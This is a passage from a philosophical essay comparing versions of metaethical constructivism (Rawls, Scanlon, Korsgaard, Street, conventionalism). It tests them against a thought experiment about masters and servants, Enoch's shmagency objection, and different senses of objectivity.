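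It might seem simpler to leave out agreement and say that the servitude is wrong because of what it does to the servants, which is also what makes it reasonable for them to reject it. Scanlon can answer that cruelty, theft and deceit harm people in very different ways but are alike in that their victims could reasonably reject a principle permitting them. Copp gave a similar answer about his ideal code. Scanlon's is more convincing because, in his theory, the servants' own objections determine whether the servitude is wrong, rather than the town's needs.

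### Korsgaard: from valuing anything to valuing humanity

A master might reply that he doesn't care about finding principles that everyone can accept. In her 1992 Tanner Lectures on Human Values, *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard tried to show that he has to value humanity if he values anything.

One of Korsgaard's examples is a lawyer whose client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer would disapprove of herself if she destroyed this will. But she has read Hume, and she believes that people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm, whereas this injustice would do only good. So she decides that her disapproval isn't a reason to keep the will. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there, since her wish to be useful is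 only another inclination that she can question.

Korsgaard's argument for an end to this questioning goes roughly like this.

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To answer, a person needs a principle that she regards as her own. If someone else imposed it, she could ask why she should follow it.
3. Which principle she adopts depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as friend, psychiatrist or Catholic.
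4. She could give up most of these identities. But she can't give up the need to have some identity, because without one she would have no reasons at all. She has this need because she is human.
5. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she is therefore also treating her humanity as something that matters.
6. So she has to value humanity.

Korsgaard concluded that "Enlightenment morality is true", but she didn't think the first three steps of her argument were enough to establish this. A person's principle might be to serve her own interests, or even to act on whatever desire she has at the moment, so the later steps have to rule out an egoist who accepts only the first three.

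She used the same reasoning against people who think our values come from our communities. Suppose a master says that a person is nothing without the traditions of his own town. He is making a claim about what all human beings need, and he thinks it matters that they get it, so he is no longer relying only on his town's traditions. This doesn't yet show that he should free anyone, but it makes it awkward for him to treat the servants' ties to one another as worthless.

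Many critics of step 5 have argued that a thing's value can depend on something that isn't itself valuable. Medicine would be worthless if nobody were ever ill, but illness isn't valuable. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) replies that to value a person just *is* to treat what that person chooses or cares about as worth pursuing. If I pursue something only because it matters to me, I am already valuing myself. She no longer relies on the general claim that whatever makes other things valuable must have value. Her new answer handles the illness example well, because taking medicine isn't a way of showing respect for an illness.

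The argument still leaves the master with only his own humanity to value. Korsgaard had conceded in 1992 that consistency can make him admit that the servant's desires are reasons for her, just as his are for him, but can't make her reasons his. Korsgaard tried to close this gap with Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. As she reads it, words can be used correctly or incorrectly only if one party lays down a use and another can follow or break it. She thought reasons can't be private property either, and that another person "must be able to get under my skin".

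This is the weakest part of her argument. A shared language explains how a master can *understand* that his servant has a reason to run away, but he might understand this perfectly and lock the door because of it.

### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that normative truths depend on the standpoint of people who value things, but she denies that every such standpoint includes morality. On her view, we find out what reasons a person has by starting with everything she values, adding the ordinary facts, and working out what follows. The standards for working this out come from what it is to value something. For example, a runner might say that finishing a marathon matters to her more than anything. If she knows that this takes training but sees no reason at all to train, she doesn't really value finishing it.

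Two masters in the town can therefore have different reasons. Felix was once cheated out of his wages and believes that nobody's work should go unpaid. He has never applied this belief to his servants, but his own values give him a reason to pay them. Georg cares only about his comfort, which gives him no such reason. The approval of 900 people makes no difference in either case.

Georg is a mild version of Gibbard's consistent Caligula. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. She doesn't find this result attractive, but she thinks the alternatives are worse, citing "the untenability of realism plus the failure of Kantian versions". If no values exist independently of valuing, and valuing doesn't commit everyone to valuing humanity, then nothing makes Caligula mistaken.

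The rest of us don't have to tolerate Caligula, though, since by our own values we have excellent reasons to lock him up. Street also compares moral commitment with love. A father might easily have had a different child, but this doesn't weaken his love for the one he has, and in her view the contingency of our moral values doesn't weaken their force either. Michael Bratman replied that love's power to move us is different from its authority. I would add that we think Caligula is making a mistake, whereas a father doesn't usually think other people are mistaken when they don't love his child as much as he does.

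Kantians have answered Street in two ways. Korsgaard argues that Caligula is incoherent, even if he never notices, because valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity. Stephen Engstrom allows that we can imagine a coherent Caligula without contradiction, but he thinks general facts about human sensibility and about how much people depend on one another rule out such a person. The second answer is easier to believe, but it is weaker when applied to emperors, who depend on others less than most people do.

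James Lenman, who shares Street's starting point in Hume, thinks that we should exclude torture for fun by deliberating as a community over time. He sees a Caligula as a sign of political collapse rather than of a fault in one man's reflection. The encyclopedia reports that Street looked for something more universal in later work. Everyone who becomes attached to anything faces the prospect of losing it, and she explored the Buddhist idea that people can escape this by identifying with awareness as such, which belongs to no one in particular. If that were the best solution for everybody, it would support an ethics of compassion for everybody, but Georg may prefer to keep his comforts and risk losing them.

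### Keeping actual agreement

Constructivists can also avoid leaving each person with their own reasons by returning to what groups actually agree on. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this view conventionalism, describes it as perhaps the oldest form of constructivism, and counts Harman and David Wong among its defenders. It holds that a group's actual agreement, within its own tradition, makes moral claims true for that group.

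Conventionalists argue that their view explains persistent moral disagreement, since there may be no shared principles of reason that could end it. It also explains why people within a group agree on so much. But disagreement could also persist because some groups are mistaken and benefit from staying mistaken, as the masters do.

The five-step argument applies to conventionalism with almost full force. A group could easily have agreed on something different, so step 2 is true, and step 3 is plausible wherever another agreement would have served about as well. Conventionalists can say that a tradition limits what its members may agree to, but those limits are also conventions. If the town's tradition has always excluded servants, Elsa has nothing to appeal to.

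### A dilemma about the conditions

The other versions avoid this problem by specifying conditions for agreement, but Russ Shafer-Landau and Mark Timmons both argued in 2003 that these conditions create a new problem.

- If they include moral requirements, such as treating everyone as an equal, then at least one moral standard is correct before anybody agrees to anything. The procedure presupposes part of what it was supposed to ground.
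- If they include no moral requirements, nothing ensures that the results will be acceptable. Suitably callous agents might agree to the servitude.

Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers illustrate the difficulty. Neither group knows who they will be, but Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to be anyone and choose the servitude, while Rawls's ignore the odds and choose freedom. We might prefer Rawls's procedure because it is fairer, or because it gives the right answer about servitude, but either way we would be relying on a moral judgement that neither procedure produced. Timmons argues that constructivists can't break a tie between competing sets of constructed principles without begging the question.

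Rawls openly put moral ideas into his conditions. The veil reflects the idea that people are free and equal, and that nobody deserves a better deal because of their birth. He thought we should adjust the procedure and our considered convictions to each other until they fit, a method he called reflective equilibrium. He described constructivism as a view about what the soundest moral doctrine would look like once we had finished reflecting. The method is circular, but it draws on many convictions, and a conviction that fits with many others is better supported than one that doesn't. It will help people who already regard the servants as equals to work out what follows. But the masters could use it with a veil that covers only masters, and they might reach an equilibrium too.

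Scanlon can say that his conditions include claims about reasons but no moral requirements. A servant's objection that somebody else runs her life is a reason to reject the principle, and we can see that it is a strong reason without first deciding that the servitude is wrong. Joseph Raz objected that Scanlon's test "yields results only by presupposing moral views". Raz seems right about some cases. If a master thinks his servants owe him their labour because their ancestors lost a war, we would probably have to say that people don't inherit such debts in order to dismiss his claim, and that is a moral view.

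Scanlon also accepts that facts about reasons are not constructed. He thinks any procedure for constructing all of them would already rely on some. His constructivism therefore covers only right and wrong, and a realist about reasons could accept nearly all of it.

Onora O'Neill objected that Rawls's procedure contains heavy moral assumptions that aren't true of real people. She starts from the facts that there are many of us, that we depend on one another, and that nothing coordinates us in advance. In these conditions, she argues, we can offer one another reasons only if they rest on principles that everyone could follow. This excludes coercion and deception, because people can't all live by a principle of destroying or undermining the agency of some of them. She admits that she uses reason to defend reason, but points out that any defence of the most basic standards of reasoning must either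 use those standards or appeal to something less basic. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but a master could still ask why his principles must be ones that his servants could follow too.

Street accepts that nothing guarantees acceptable results. She would say that we can judge a result acceptable only from our own standpoint, so the guarantee critics want would have to come from a standpoint nobody occupies.

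In *Constructivism about reasons*, Southwood thinks some challenges to constructivism rest on dubious ideas of what it is. He argues that its central element is certain standards of correct reasoning, rather than a procedure or a standpoint. If so, constructivists shouldn't be embarrassed that they haven't constructed those standards, though a critic can ask what makes them correct. Realists face a similar question, and Shafer-Landau holds that some facts simply are reasons and that no illuminating explanation of this is available. Constructivists, however, promised to explain what realists take for granted.

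### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard hopes to escape the dilemma with conditions that are neither moral assumptions nor arbitrary. She calls them constitutive standards, which a thing has to meet to be the kind of thing it is. A house has to provide shelter, so we can criticise one that lets in the rain without a separate moral argument. She thinks valuing humanity is likewise part of being an agent, meaning someone who acts for reasons.

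In 2006 David Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he isn't acting unless he values humanity, the shmagent can reply that he is content with whatever he is doing instead. Chess has constitutive rules too, but they give you no reason to move your bishop diagonally unless you have some reason to play chess.

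Korsgaard's defenders reply that people can stop playing chess and do something else, whereas nobody can decide to stop being an agent without acting. The shmagent also asks for a *reason* to be an agent, and weighing reasons is what agents do. Several philosophers, including David Velleman and Connie Rosati, have concluded that his question isn't genuine.

Enoch answered that something can be inescapable without having any authority. Suppose guards force a prisoner to play chess every day. He can't avoid the game, but he may have no reason to care whether he wins. This seems correct, so the defenders need to show more than inescapability.

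Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, argues that both sides have overestimated Enoch's objection because they misunderstood where agency's norms get their authority. According to the encyclopedia, he connects reasons with sound practical reasoning. If a reason is just something that counts in favour of something else in sound reasoning, then nobody needs a further reason to care about the standards of such reasoning. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This is plausible, since a woman may have had no reason to become a mother, but once she has a child she has a reason to feed it.

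For the servants, the reply depends on what agency requires. If it requires only that people be consistent and take the means to their ends, the masters who organise the night patrols fully qualify as agents. According to the encyclopedia, most Kantians deny that anyone can derive moral obligations from bare rationality alone. Luca Ferrero thinks the appeal to inescapability defends against Enoch's objection but can't support a robust morality. Constructivists increasingly treat the standards of agency as only part of an account of moral authority.

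Korsgaard's account also faces a problem about wrongdoing. If valuing humanity is part of acting, a master who doesn't value it would seem not to be acting, and we could hardly blame him for what he does. Korsgaard replies that to act, an agent only has to *try* to follow the principles of practical reason. Someone who follows them badly is still acting, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. But a master who keeps a servant locked up doesn't seem to be trying to respect her and failing.

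### The kinds of objectivity that remain

The table compares the five versions, assuming each argument works as its author intends. "Same from every standpoint" means standpoint-invariance, which Hopster proposed as a sense of "objective".

| Version | Stance-independent? | Can a whole society be wrong? | Same from every standpoint? | Binding whatever one wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | No | Yes | Only for people who accept the ideals behind the veil | As a matter of justice, yes |
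| Scanlon | Not for right and wrong, though he doesn't construct reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Korsgaard | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Street | No | Yes, if its members misjudge what follows from their own values | No | No, it depends on what one values |
| Conventionalism | No | Only about what its own agreement implies | No | Only within the group, if at all |

All five give up stance-independence for claims about right and wrong, at least in the sense of being true regardless of what anyone would agree to. Korsgaard does so explicitly. She once thought her argument showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but by 2021 she held that valuing comes before value and that valuers confer all value. Constructivists do worse in this one respect than a cohesion theorist, who can say that a rule holds the town together regardless of what anyone would think of it.

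Scanlon's theory is a less clear case. Whether a servant could reasonably reject a principle depends on the reasons she has, not on what she would say. If those reasons don't depend on anyone's attitude to her servitude, its wrongness hardly does either, and the agreement mainly serves to show how different people's reasons bear on one another.

Rawls thought we don't need the realist's kind of objectivity. He held that a principle is objective enough if people who disagree can all reason their way to it from a suitable point of view. If step 4 uses "objective" in this practical sense, the argument counts against his theory only if its defenders can show that the choice behind the veil is merely conventional, meaning that the choosers might just as well have picked other principles. But people who don't know whether they will be servants can't be indifferent between freedom and servitude.

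The versions also respond differently to step 2. Rawls and Scanlon can accept it and reject step 3, since for human beings no principle permitting the servitude would do as well as one forbidding it. Korsgaard would reject step 2, at least for the value of humanity, because any creature that can ask whether its desires are reasons would have to value its own capacity to ask. Street has to accept that even our firmest values could have been different. She can say that nothing would serve as well as a rule against torture for people who value what most of us do, but this reply doesn't extend to Caligula, who doesn't share those values.
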